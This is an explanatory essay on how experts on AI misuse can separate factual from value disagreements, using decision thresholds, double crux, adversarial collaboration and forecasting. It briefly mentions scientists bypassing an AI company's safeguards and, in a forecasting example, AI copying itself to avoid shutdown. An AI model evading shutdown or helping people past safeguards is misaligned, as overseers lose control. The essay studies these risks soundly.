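# Separating Facts from Values in Expert Disagreement about AI Misuse

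## What do experts disagree about when they discuss AI misuse?

Catastrophic misuse of AI is when people deliberately use AI to cause very large harm, chiefly through biological weapons or cyberattacks. Someone might use AI to help make or spread a dangerous pathogen or toxin, or to find flaws in software and break into the systems that depend on it. The knowledge involved is dual-use, meaning that it serves protection as well as attack. A model that finds holes in software also helps the people who patch them, and a Google DeepMind researcher has warned that the information behind a vaccine can also help create a bioweapon (Chivers, 2026, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*). Misuse is narrower than "AI risk", which also includes accidents and AI systems that escape human control, so an estimate of AI risk in general is not an estimate of misuse.

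Experts disagree about how likely such an attack is and how much AI adds to the danger. They also disagree about what society should give up to prevent one. These arguments tend to get mixed together, as two American reports on AI and biology show.

### Two reports that seem to contradict each other

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) is the less alarming of the two. Its expert committee found that AI tools can already design toxins, though these would probably cause only local harm. Some tools may predict particular features linked to a pathogen's virulence, but poor data limits them. No tool could design a new virus, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so. Someone would also have to turn a design into a physical organism, which AI does not necessarily make easier. The committee recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which agencies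 watch for certain datasets and capabilities and step up their assessments and safeguards when these appear.

In December of the same year, RAND, a US policy research institute, published a far more urgent paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025). Brent and McKelvey held conversations with three general chatbots from 2024 and concluded that such models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. They judged the chatbots' guidance accurate for their test case, recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They went further in an earlier version, the preprint *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), which called for better tests of AI models while conceding that the window for putting those tests to real use "may have already closed".

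These teams mostly studied different things. The National Academies committee studied tools that learn from biological data, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins, and placed general chatbots outside its scope. It focused mainly on design, while Brent and McKelvey studied chatbots and asked about making a virus that already exists. A chatbot could coach someone through making an existing virus even if no AI tool can design a new one. The committee also worked without classified information and said it was not offering a threat assessment.

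The distinction between the two kinds of AI has since become less clear. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and found that they could choose biological tools and begin to operate them. That could lower the expertise a person needs to use such tools. Both 2025 reports also describe AI systems that newer ones have long since surpassed, so the reports are more useful as an example of how experts come to disagree than as a guide to what AI can do at the end of 2026.

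### Verbal, factual and evaluative disagreement

Part of this dispute is what philosophers call verbal. According to Chalmers in *Verbal Disputes*, a dispute is verbal when the parties disagree about what an expression means and their dispute arises *wholly* from that disagreement. His stock example, taken from William James, is of a man who circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Onlookers argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the animal, but not if it means passing its front, sides and back. Once the onlookers agree on which meaning to use, they have nothing left to argue about.

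A rough test for any dispute is therefore to fix the meaning of the key term and see what disagreement remains. If we replace "AI" with "protein-design tools" in one report and "chatbots" in the other, most of the apparent contradiction disappears. Some remains because the term "tacit knowledge" also causes trouble. It roughly means the know-how that a trained scientist has and a written protocol lacks. Many experts find it reassuring that a would-be attacker cannot download this knowledge, but Brent and McKelvey think the reassurance is false. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) sets out their definition, under which knowledge stops being tacit as soon as somebody puts it into words. It follows almost from the definition alone that a chatbot that can describe a procedure well removes much of the barrier.

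Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a George Mason University researcher who studies weapons programmes, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that this view of tacit knowledge is too narrow. She includes habits that scientists do not know they have and knowledge that a team holds jointly and loses when its members part, neither of which a chatbot can recite.

Even if the two sides agreed on one definition, they would still disagree about the factual question of how far a person with little training can get with good written guidance. Brent and McKelvey cite the Norwegian ultranationalist Anders Breivik, who had no formal scientific training but made explosives with the help of online sources. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites a Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, whose staff received detailed protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon but needed five years to produce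 it. They closed the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute that had designed the weapon came to work beside them. Neither case settles much, because both predate chatbots, making explosives differs from making viruses, and a state factory scaling up production faced different problems from one person who can consult a chatbot at any time. The chatbot conversations are evidence of what a model can explain, but not of how much further its user would get in the lab than someone with a search engine.

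Experts use "increases the risk" loosely. A more precise term is *uplift*, which means how much better a person can do a task with AI than without it. In 2024, RAND reported that the language models available at the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. A year later, two researchers writing for RAND were much more pessimistic. They assessed different models and used a different method, so the two findings may conflict less than they seem to.

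The word "misuse" is also ambiguous. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina described five cases that the AI company Anthropic had published about its Claude models, and introduced them as people trying to do harm. Analysts discussing what appears to be the same disclosure in the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) noted that the users were working scientists who had bypassed the company's safeguards, and that Anthropic did not assert any harmful intent. Whether these were cases of misuse depends partly on how the word is defined and partly on what the scientists intended, a factual question that outsiders can't easily answer.

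The remaining kind of disagreement is about values, meaning what matters and how much. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants governments to avoid turning to regulation first, and to base any rules on observation of what scientists can really do with AI. Brent and McKelvey want stronger safeguards, including limits on who can use the most powerful models. Their different readings of the facts explain some of this, but the disagreement is also partly about whether it is worse to hold back useful research over a danger that never arrives or to wait for proof until an outbreak occurs. The National Academies committee wrote that there is "no unassailably objective formula" for deciding where resources should go, and that the balance often depends on how the people in charge perceive the risks.

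### Cruxes and double crux

A person's *crux* is a question whose answer would change their view on a larger question, such as whether a company should let anyone download its newest model. One person's view may depend on whether somebody without laboratory training would get further with this model than with a search engine. This is a *factual crux*, because it concerns what is the case, what causes what, or what will happen. Another person's view may depend on whether a small cut in the chance of a pandemic is worth a year's delay to some medical research. This is a *value crux*, because it concerns what matters, how much it matters, or what risk is acceptable.

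The best-known method for finding cruxes is "double crux", which Duncan Sabien described in 2016 for the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that runs workshops on reasoning. Two people who disagree about a claim A look for a second claim B that they also disagree about and that would change either person's mind about A. In Sabien's example, A is that middle-school students should wear uniforms. B might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. The supporter would drop A if B were false, and the opponent would accept A if B were true. The pair should first define their terms, use numbers where they can, and talk about what someone could observe. They then repeat the search, moving from B to a more concrete C, until they reach something they can research or test. Sabien considers finding B to be progress in itself, because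 the two now agree on what the argument depends on.

Double crux works most naturally for disagreements about facts. Sabien lists among its prerequisites a belief that almost any well-defined question has a clear-cut answer, even whether orange is a better colour than green. Someone who doubts this will expect the search to stall when it reaches a crux about values. Sometimes there is also no single crux, as when a person's view rests on eight considerations, any five of which would be enough to support it. Sabien presented the method as a folk recipe drawn from teaching experience, and Sabien's later handbook chapter, *Double Crux*, is still labelled "Preliminary/tentative".

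### Putting numbers on factual disagreement

Many of the factual questions that divide experts on misuse are about the future, so researchers ask experts for probabilities. An expert who gives an event a 2% chance expects about one in fifty of the events they rate at 2% to happen. The question needs a date and a threshold of harm, because an attack that kills a hundred people and an attack that kills a million need separate forecasts. If two experts have different attacks in mind, their dispute is again verbal.

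Researchers usually summarise a group's answers by the *median*, the middle value when the answers are in order. If eight experts answer 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.7%, 1%, 3%, 8%, 12% and 40%, the median is 2%, midway between the fourth and fifth answers. The average is about 8%, because the one answer of 40% raises it. The *interquartile range* covers the middle half of the answers, here from 0.5% to 10%. A wide range means that the experts disagree a lot, however precise the median looks. Experts whose answers fall in a narrow range agree with each other, but they could all be wrong.

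Some studies put the same questions to *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock popularised the term through his work on forecasting tournaments. Their record is evidence of skill, but it is hard to say how much of that skill carries over to rare disasters. A common scoring rule, the Brier score, penalises a forecaster by the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If no attack comes, a forecaster who said 1% is penalised 0.0001 and one who said 5% is penalised 0.0025. Both scores look excellent, although the second forecaster thought an attack five times as likely.

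### Who takes part, and what depends on it

Biosecurity specialists and virologists know about pathogens and laboratories, security researchers know how attackers break into computer systems, and AI researchers know what the models can do. Superforecasters lack deep knowledge of these subjects but are practiced at judging probabilities. Profession does not reliably predict opinion. In 2025, Sara Hooker and her co-authors, working in AI research, reviewed the evidence on chatbots and on biological tools separately. They found the studies immature and often speculative, and saw no immediate risk from the systems of the time. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) attributed part of the uncertainty to governments and companies keeping key findings about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks confidential.

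These arguments affect practical decisions, such as whether developers should publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Publication lets researchers everywhere study and adapt a model, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall the weights afterwards and that users can remove the safeguards. Another such decision is whether governments should require safeguards at all. The Congressional Research Service found in November 2026 that no US federal law gives regulators broad authority over AI and that companies largely follow their own frameworks.

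Suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders by checking who is buying and whether the sequence could be dangerous. A White House policy of 5 November 2026 requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy only from certified suppliers that do this. The policy does not cover private laboratories and companies without such funding. Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan argue in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that Congress should close this gap. Screening has unusually wide support. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes backing from both main US parties and from industry. People can favour screening without agreeing about AI, because dangerous pathogens were already a threat before chatbots existed.

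That sort of agreement is harder to find on model weights or compulsory safeguards, where it helps to know whether experts disagree about facts or values. If two experts want different rules because one expects a chatbot to give novices a lot of uplift and the other expects almost none, a good experiment could bring them to agree. If they expect the same uplift but differ over how much medical research to risk for safety, no experiment can settle the question, and they will have to bargain, vote, or persuade each other about what is worth protecting. People who confuse the two cases can spend years collecting data that neither side would act on, or mistake an opponent's lower estimate of the danger for indifference to the victims.

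## How can a dispute be split into factual and value parts?

People can often split a dispute by dividing one question into two. Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981) do this in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values* with the decision to build a nuclear power plant. Scientists can try to work out how many cancers a year the plant's radiation will cause, but radiation research can't determine how many cancers a year people should accept in exchange for the electricity. Decision analysis, the formal study of choices under uncertainty, puts both answers into one formula, so anyone can calculate how much each contributes to a disagreement.

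### The decision threshold

Suppose a government is considering a restriction on AI, such as a ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models. Let *d* be the amount by which the restriction would reduce the probability of a catastrophic attack over the next ten years. Let *L* be the loss if the attack happens and *C* the cost of the restriction. The usual starting rule, which goes by expected value and has rivals, is to restrict if

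*d* × *L* > *C*

or in words, if the loss that the restriction prevents on average is greater than its cost. Dividing both sides by *L* gives *d* > *C*/*L*. The fraction *C*/*L* is the *decision threshold*, *t*, the reduction in risk above which the restriction is worth having. If the restriction costs one five-hundredth of what the attack would cost, *t* is 0.2%, and the restriction has to lower the probability of an attack by more than 0.2 percentage points.

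*d* is the amount by which the restriction would reduce the probability of an attack, not the probability itself. Two people might both put that probability at 5% without the restriction. If one thinks the restriction would lower it to 4%, their *d* is 1 percentage point. If the other expects most attackers to switch to a model from another country, so that the restriction would lower it only to 4.95%, their *d* is 0.05 percentage points. Their estimates of the restriction's effect differ by a factor of twenty, but a survey question about only the probability of an attack would not reveal this disagreement.

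The threshold also reflects how someone compares two mistakes. A government that restricts needlessly wastes *C*. A government that fails to restrict when this would have prevented an attack loses *L*, less the *C* it saved. If the restriction never causes an attack, *d* is the chance that it prevents one, and the expected losses from the two mistakes are equal when (1 − *d*) × *C* = *d* × (*L* − *C*), which simplifies to *d* = *C*/*L*. Someone with a low threshold would therefore much rather restrict needlessly than allow a preventable attack. The American psychologist Kenneth Hammond emphasised that policies made under uncertainty can go wrong in either direction, and held that the mistakes will favour one group over another (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018, *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*).

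### What is factual and what is evaluative

The reduction in risk, *d*, is a factual matter, since it combines a forecast with a causal claim. *L* and *C* each have factual and value parts. How many people an attack would kill is a factual question, but how bad each death is compared with other losses is a question of value. Similarly, researchers can try to estimate how much research a restriction would prevent and how long it would delay a new medicine, but they can't discover by research how much weight to give the delay or whether scientific openness is valuable in itself.

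This means that *t* reflects a person's factual beliefs as well as their values. Suppose an attack would kill a million people, and the restriction would cause 2,000 deaths by delaying medical research. A person who counts all these deaths equally, and counts nothing else, has a threshold of 2,000 divided by 1,000,000, or 0.2%. Another person might have a threshold of 2% because they think the delay would cause 20,000 deaths, which is a disagreement about a fact. Or they might accept the figure of 2,000 but consider the loss of open research as bad as another 18,000 deaths, which is a disagreement about values. To find out which kind of disagreement it is, we have to ask how each person arrived at *C* and *L*.

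### Exchanging facts and values

Suppose, with invented numbers, that expert A counts only lives and has a *t* of 0.2%, while expert B also values openness and has a *t* of 2%. Both accept the same death toll and the same loss of research, so their thresholds differ only because of their values. Suppose also that A thinks the restriction would work fairly well (*d* = 1%), while B expects attackers to go elsewhere (*d* = 0.05%). A wants the restriction because 1% is more than 0.2%, and B opposes it because 0.05% is less than 2%.

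To find out what separates them, we can give each expert's facts to a person with the other's values.

| | A's values (*t* = 0.2%) | B's values (*t* = 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| **A's facts (*d* = 1%)** | Restrict | Do not restrict |
| **B's facts (*d* = 0.05%)** | Do not restrict | Do not restrict |

Only the combination of A's facts and A's values favours restriction. A would therefore agree with B after accepting either B's facts or B's values, while B would have to accept both A's facts and A's values to agree with A.

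The factual disagreement and the value disagreement are both cruxes for A, but neither is a crux for B. In Sabien's double crux method, people look for a claim that would change either person's mind, and these two could search for a long time without finding one, however honest they were. The example also shows that how useful research is can depend on its result. A study that proved B right about the facts would end the argument, but B would still say no if it proved A right.

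### How much of the disagreement is factual?

The ratio *d*/*t* shows how comfortably the restriction passes or fails a person's test. Above 1 it passes. A's ratio is 5 and B's is 0.025, so A's is 200 times as large. That 200 is the product of a factor of 20 from the facts (1% against 0.05%) and a factor of 10 from the values (2% against 0.2%). Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so on a logarithmic scale the two parts add up exactly:

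log₁₀(*d*A/*t*A) − log₁₀(*d*B/*t*B) = log₁₀(*d*A/*d*B) + log₁₀(*t*B/*t*A)

2.30 = 1.30 + 1.00

About 57% of the gap between A and B is factual, then, and about 43% is about values.

We use logarithms so that the shares of the gap due to facts and to values don't depend on which is changed first. If we subtracted the ratios instead, the gap would be 4.975 and the order would matter. If A took on B's facts first, A's ratio would fall from 5 to 0.25, and the facts would seem to account for about 95% of the gap. If A took on B's values first, the ratio would fall to 0.5, and the facts would seem to account for less than 10%, because the change in values would already have closed most of the gap.

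A person's *margin* is log₁₀(*d*/*t*). The gap between two margins has a clear factual share, but a difference in decisions does not, because a decision can only be yes or no. Replacing either A's facts or A's values with B's changes A's decision from "restrict" to "do not restrict", so each accounts for the whole difference. Replacing only B's facts or only B's values with A's leaves B's decision unchanged, so neither accounts for any of it. The results differ because A is 0.70 above the line between yes and no, while B is 1.60 below it. Gaps of 1.30 and 1.00 are each large enough to move A across the line, but only the two together can move B. Someone could average the results and call the disagreement half factual, but they would also get half if the experts' facts differed by a factor of a thousand and their values by just enough to matter.

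This arithmetic doesn't work if a person thinks the restriction would achieve nothing, which makes *d* zero, or would make an attack more likely, which makes *d* negative. Neither zero nor a negative number has a real logarithm, so the gap can't be divided into factual and value parts, although the conclusion is still clear.

A more practical worry is that people apply their own views inconsistently. Dhami and Mumpower describe experiments in which pairs of people who judged by conflicting rules had to agree on answers to a series of problems. Over time their rules became more alike, but they kept disagreeing because each person had become erratic in applying the new rule. In Berndt Brehmer's 1976 review of this work, inconsistency accounted for more of the conflict than real differences between the rules did. Those were laboratory tasks with correct answers, and the proportion may differ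 among biosecurity experts. But an expert who says 1% today might have said 0.3% last week, so a gap calculated from one answer per expert may partly reflect inconsistency rather than disagreement about facts or values.

### When a large disagreement makes no difference

Two experts can disagree as much as A and B do and still favour the same decision. Suppose a restriction is much less burdensome, so everyone's threshold is lower. One invented expert has a *d* of 5% and a *t* of 0.02%, and another has a *d* of 0.25% and a *t* of 0.2%. They differ by a factor of 20 on the facts and 10 on the values, as A and B do, and the gap between their margins is again 2.30. But both estimates are above both thresholds, so the restriction is justified under all four combinations of facts and values, and the experts don't need to resolve their disagreement to make this decision.

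The two experts' disagreement would matter if the restriction cost ten times as much. Their thresholds would rise to 0.2% and 2%, and the second expert, who expects a reduction of only 0.25%, would oppose it. Whether a disagreement matters therefore depends on the proposal. Screening of DNA orders may have such wide support partly because it is fairly cheap, so most people's thresholds for it are probably low.

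### The Denver police bullets

The best-known attempt to separate facts from values in a live public dispute concerned police ammunition. In 1974 the Denver Police Department wanted to replace the round-nosed bullets in its handguns, arguing that they had too little "stopping effectiveness", the ability to incapacitate a person so that they cannot shoot back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which he said would flatten on impact and so stop people more reliably, penetrate less and ricochet less. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups, said that the new bullets were "dum-dums", an outlawed type, and that they caused worse injuries. The proposed *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974) would have banned them. The city held public hearings, and both sides turned to ballistics experts for support.

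Hammond and his colleague Leonard Adelman described their part in the dispute in *Science, Values, and Human Judgment*, published in *Science* in 1976. According to Dhami and Mumpower, the two psychologists thought the debate had gone wrong because everyone was arguing for or against particular bullets. A person who says "we should use this bullet" is making a claim about both what a bullet should do and what this one does, and listeners cannot tell which part they disagree with. Hammond and Adelman wrote that the policy makers had ended up acting as unqualified ballistics experts, and the ballistics experts as poor policy makers.

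Hammond and Adelman began by asking the policy makers what mattered in a bullet, rather than which bullet was best. This produced three dimensions: stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury, and the probability of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each dimension, without having to say which one Denver should buy. Hammond and Adelman gave the three dimensions equal weight and combined the weights with the experts' ratings to find the best bullet. It had more stopping effectiveness than the bullet then in use and was less likely to cause serious injury or threaten bystanders. The police department and the city council accepted it, and the police began to use it.

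The result depended heavily on the facts. The police wanted the hollow-point for its stopping effectiveness, and opponents argued that it would cause worse injuries. If every bullet that stopped people better also injured them more, Denver would have had to choose between the safety of its officers and the safety of the people they shot. The experts' ratings showed that at least one bullet was better than the old one in all three respects. Someone who cared almost entirely about officers would have preferred it to the old one, and so would someone who cared almost entirely about bystanders. The weights made no difference to that comparison, just as the thresholds made no difference to the two experts who agreed on the cheap restriction. The weights mattered only for choosing among the possible replacements. The argument about bystanders later helped the case for hollow-points elsewhere. The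 Civilian Complaint Review Board's *Report of the Committee on Hollow-Point Bullets* (1998) records that New York's police commanders said the transit and housing police had switched to hollow-points earlier to reduce ricochets and bullets that pass through their target.

Giving each dimension equal weight is a value judgement, even though it sounds neutral. The weights were also less equal than they look, because the ballistics experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated. When two dimensions largely measure the same thing, giving each a third of the weight gives that thing two thirds. In an invented example with scores out of 100, where higher is better, bullet X scores 90 for stopping effectiveness, 40 for avoiding serious injury and 40 for sparing bystanders. Bullet Y scores 50, 70 and 70. With equal weights, Y wins by about 63 to 57.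 If the officials combine injury and bystanders into one dimension, "harm", and give harm and stopping effectiveness half the weight each, X wins by 65 to 60. In both cases the officials could say that they weighted everything equally. The choice of dimensions matters too, because anything left off the list gets a weight of zero.

The city's acceptance shows that the procedure helped to end a quarrel, which is valuable, but it is not evidence that the experts' ratings were accurate.

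Dhami and Mumpower summarise the general lessons that Adelman later drew from Denver and similar projects. Policy makers should be responsible for the value judgements and technical experts for the factual ones, and an explicit calculation should combine the two, so that everyone can see how the result follows from them. Adelman treated the final choice as a third kind of judgement, because it depends on both of the others. Hammond had similarly distinguished disagreements about what is or was the case, what will happen, what ought to be, and what to do. In the threshold formula, disagreement about what to do comes last, after *d*, *L* and *C*. Hammond continued to press for such methods. In *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge*, Hammond, Harvey and Hastie (1992) argued that policy often fails to make good use of science because people overlook existing methods for coping with uncertainty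 in scientific judgements.

A committee on AI misuse could copy most of the Denver procedure. Biosecurity and security experts would estimate the death toll, the research lost and *d*, and elected officials would set the weights. The factual half would be much harder than in Denver. The US government was already paying for tests of police bullets. The National Institute of Law Enforcement and Criminal Justice's *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition* describes how an army laboratory, under a contract of September 1973, compared factory-loaded cartridges by their potential to incapacitate. No laboratory can measure *d* for a restriction on AI in this way, because *d* depends on what attackers would decide to do. The weights would also matter more, because a restriction on AI is unlikely to turn out better than no restriction in every respect, the way the new bullet did against the old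 one.

### Stating the factual part so that it can be tested

Critics of such exercises object that nobody can fully separate facts from values, and Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* is a well-known statement of the case against value-free science. Mazur and colleagues think that in a practical dispute it is enough to remove the blatant value judgements, and that values everyone shares can stay mixed in with the facts without causing trouble. They worry more about factual claims that one side has worded so that they can't be proved wrong. For example, one scientist who opposed supersonic airliners proposed the claim that their exhaust would reduce ozone in the stratosphere by "up to 20 percent", which any reduction above zero would bear out.

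The sociologist Allan Mazur tested whether a neutral referee could get hostile experts to do better. He chose a dispute over very high-voltage power lines, which citizens' groups in upstate New York and Minnesota opposed. Some of their objections were about values, such as farmers' right to refuse to sell their land, and others were about whether the electromagnetic fields around the lines harm people. Mazur wrote to the lines' main technical critics, Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, and to four experts who thought the fields safe, and asked them all to help him list the disputed facts. Marino and Becker later joined him in writing up the episode.

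In their first list, Marino and Becker claimed that the fields can cause biological effects in people, that the fields around power lines are likely to do so, and that nobody can show that any likely effect is harmless. Most of the other experts called this vague and untestable. To refute the first claim, they would have had to prove that no biological effect is possible, and the word "likely" in the second had no agreed meaning. In a new list, Marino and Becker predicted that people who had lived with the field of a particular design of 765-kilovolt line for as little as five years would differ from similar people who had not. They named four areas of difference, including growth and biological stress, and gave examples of what to measure in each. Two of the four opposing experts found this specific enough to say that they disagreed with it. A third still thought it almost impossible to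 judge but suggested how to improve it, and the fourth did not comment.

The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding. Marino and Becker had thought that one of their opponents ruled out any biological effect from weak fields, but he told Mazur that he did not. The two sides had been fighting since 1974 with almost no direct contact. The trial was small, only the critics of the lines wrote lists, and it was the referee who judged it largely successful. Still, arguments about AI often have the same fault as the first list. "AI could help terrorists build a biological weapon" is about as hard to refute as "the fields can cause biological effects". People could test a more specific claim, such as that novices who use a particular model for eight weeks will complete more of a specified set of laboratory tasks than similar novices with only a search engine.

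Mazur had hoped to hold a debate next, as a trial run for a "science court". In this proposed hearing, opposing experts would argue disputed facts before a panel of judges. The experts who thought the lines were safe refused to take part. One said that a debate might give Marino's arguments undeserved scientific credibility, and another said that an untried court might "go wrong". Mazur and colleagues concluded that many technical controversies are mainly about political goals, and that a ruling on the facts would probably not change either side's position. They still thought a ruling was worth having, for the benefit of affected people who had not yet taken a side.

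## How are factual cruxes found and measured?

Some psychologists have had more success than Mazur in bringing opponents together, by letting them design the test themselves. They call this *adversarial collaboration*, a joint project in which opponents agree in advance on what evidence would shift their views.

### Adversarial collaboration

The best-known early example dates from 2001, when Barbara Mellers refereed a dispute between two other psychologists, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman. The dispute was about the conjunction effect, people's tendency to judge a combination of two things more probable than one of them alone. Many people who read about a politically active woman think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig argued that the error disappears when people are asked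 how many of 100 such women fit each description, and Kahneman doubted it. They agreed on experiments to test the claim and published the results in a joint paper with Mellers.

The University of Pennsylvania's Adversarial Collaboration Project has since tried to make such work more common. Few social scientists seek out an opponent, but many responded enthusiastically when the project approached them, psychologist Cory Clark says in Grove's *‘Adversarial collaboration’ makes feuding scholars work together*. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) summarises the rules and refers readers to the project. Each side must show it can describe the other's view fairly. Before anyone collects data, the two sides agree on which results would move each towards the other, and a neutral umpire often holds them to this.

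Describing the other side's view helps to expose verbal disputes early, and agreeing on the test beforehand makes it harder for the loser to dismiss it afterwards. Clark (2022) argues that this matters because scholars' prior beliefs influence how they judge research, and because scholars choose methods and analyses that favour the conclusions they want. Opponents have the reverse incentive, and Ceci and colleagues (2025) argue that each side's strong motive to test the other's predictions severely should give everyone more confidence in the conclusions. Mayo quotes this passage with approval in *severity and adversarial collaborations*.

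In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether they or their opponents had changed their minds. They contacted 87 scholars from 18 projects, and 29 replied, from 13 of the projects. About ten (34%) reported that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, seven (24%) reported no change, and twelve (41%) gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated, such as that the study had shown when each side's theory holds. Nobody thought the results had favoured the opponent, and five complained that the opponent had changed too little given the evidence. Of the 29, 27 would do it again, nine of them only in the right circumstances.

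All 29 came from projects that had finished or nearly finished, so people who gave up halfway are missing. They also reported on their own open-mindedness, and nobody measured their beliefs before and after. I expect the figure would be lower than 34% among experts who had not volunteered.

Opponents can also agree on a test that matters little to some of them. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (2025), a paper from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, explains that the experimenters need a question on which every theory makes a prediction, and that when the theories are very different, this question may be a side issue for some of them.

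Adversarial collaboration, like double crux, works less well for disputes about values. Heterodox Academy's *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship* suggests that it may still help if people can extract shared factual claims from those disputes. People who disagree about AI misuse would therefore have to separate the factual part of their dispute from the part about values before they could collaborate on the factual part.

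Language models may make some of this work easier. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used them to set out the rival claims in a debate about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and to draft experiments. The researchers refined the drafts and ran two experiments, and the two camps' confidence in the key hypotheses converged after they saw the results. The study didn't include a comparison collaboration without AI, so the experiments alone might have had the same effect.

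### Replacing the experiment with a forecast

Psychologists can often run the experiment they need within months, but nobody can run one to test the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, adapted adversarial collaboration to this problem by asking opponents to look for early signs that would change their forecasts.

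The project was about AI risk in general, not misuse. Its *ultimate question*, U, was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined this as human extinction, or a collapse in which either annual world output stayed below $1 trillion or the population stayed below one million for at least a million years. A candidate crux, C, was a question that would be answered much sooner, usually by 2030. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The participants spent about ten minutes each on forecasts for 33 questions and about an hour each on four more detailed ones.

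The project's public data, Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, contain three numbers for each person and question:

- P(U), the probability of the catastrophe
- P(C), the probability that the answer to the crux question is yes
- P(U | C), the probability of the catastrophe if the answer is yes

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, and if it does, she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%. FRI did not ask what people would believe if the answer were no, because the three numbers already determine it. Alice's 20% has to be the average of her two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely each case is, so

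P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)] / [1 − P(C)]

= (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 = 15.7%

### Value of information

The *value of information* (VOI) of a question is how much a person expects its answer to change their belief. FRI measures the change with the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. In base 10, someone who gave 10% to an event that happened scores −1, and someone who gave it 1% scores −2. Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a move from 15% to 18%.

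Alice's VOI is the improvement in her score that she expects from learning the answer to C. If the answer is yes, she moves to 28%, and by her new lights this beats her old forecast of 20% by an average of

0.28 × log₁₀(0.28/0.20) + 0.72 × log₁₀(0.72/0.80) = 0.00797

The 0.28 term covers the case in which the catastrophe happens, and the 0.72 term the case in which it does not. If the answer is no, the same calculation with 15.7% gives 0.00267. Weighting the two results by their probabilities gives

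VOI = 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045

Each of the two results is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Their weighted average is the mutual information of C and U.

A VOI of 0.0045 means little on its own, so FRI compares it with the best possible question, which would tell Alice for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. That would be worth

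−0.20 × log₁₀(0.20) − 0.80 × log₁₀(0.80) = 0.217

which is the *entropy* of U, a measure of how uncertain she is. Alice's question therefore achieves 0.0045/0.217, or 2.1%, of the maximum. (The percentage is the same whichever base the logarithms have.) A rise from 20% to 28% may sound dramatic, but it would leave Alice about as unsure as before whether the catastrophe will happen.

The percentage also gives a fairer comparison between people who start from very different estimates. Someone who puts the probability of the catastrophe at 0.1% is already almost certain it won't happen, so even the perfect question has a VOI of only 0.0034 for them, which is less than Alice expects to gain from her one imperfect question.

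Some questions have no value for a particular person. One question asked whether, by 2030, at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks would rely on AI and a breach would have killed or injured at least a hundred people. A participant with the alias Eve gave this a 15% chance, but her estimate of existential catastrophe was 3% whether or not it happened, so her VOI was zero. The question could still be useful for studying misuse. If U were a cyberattack that killed ten thousand people, Eve might have found the same question very informative.

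### Red flags

People often use "crux" for any event that would greatly change their mind. Rosenberg and colleagues call an event a *red flag* if it would make someone much more worried, however unlikely it is. One of their red flags was a pair of disasters caused by AI before 2030, the first killing at least 10,000 people or doing $1 billion of damage, and the second about ten times as bad. A terrorist attack with a biological weapon that AI had made much more dangerous could count as one of these disasters. The median sceptic would have raised their estimated risk of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3% after such disasters, but gave them only about a 0.2% chance of happening, so the question had a low value of information (VOI).

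Suppose Alice gives some event a 1% chance of happening, but it would raise her estimate from 20% to 60%. Its VOI is about 0.0017, well under half that of the question about AI copying itself. A government deciding what to watch for should still include the event, but a funder who wants a study that will probably teach people something should choose a different question.

### Value of discrimination

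Two people can learn a lot from the answer to a question without coming any closer to agreement. A question's *value of discrimination* (VOD) is how much its answer is expected to narrow or widen the gap between their views. If the gap is expected to narrow, the VOD is positive and the question is a *convergent crux*. If it is expected to widen, the VOD is negative and the question is a *divergent crux*.

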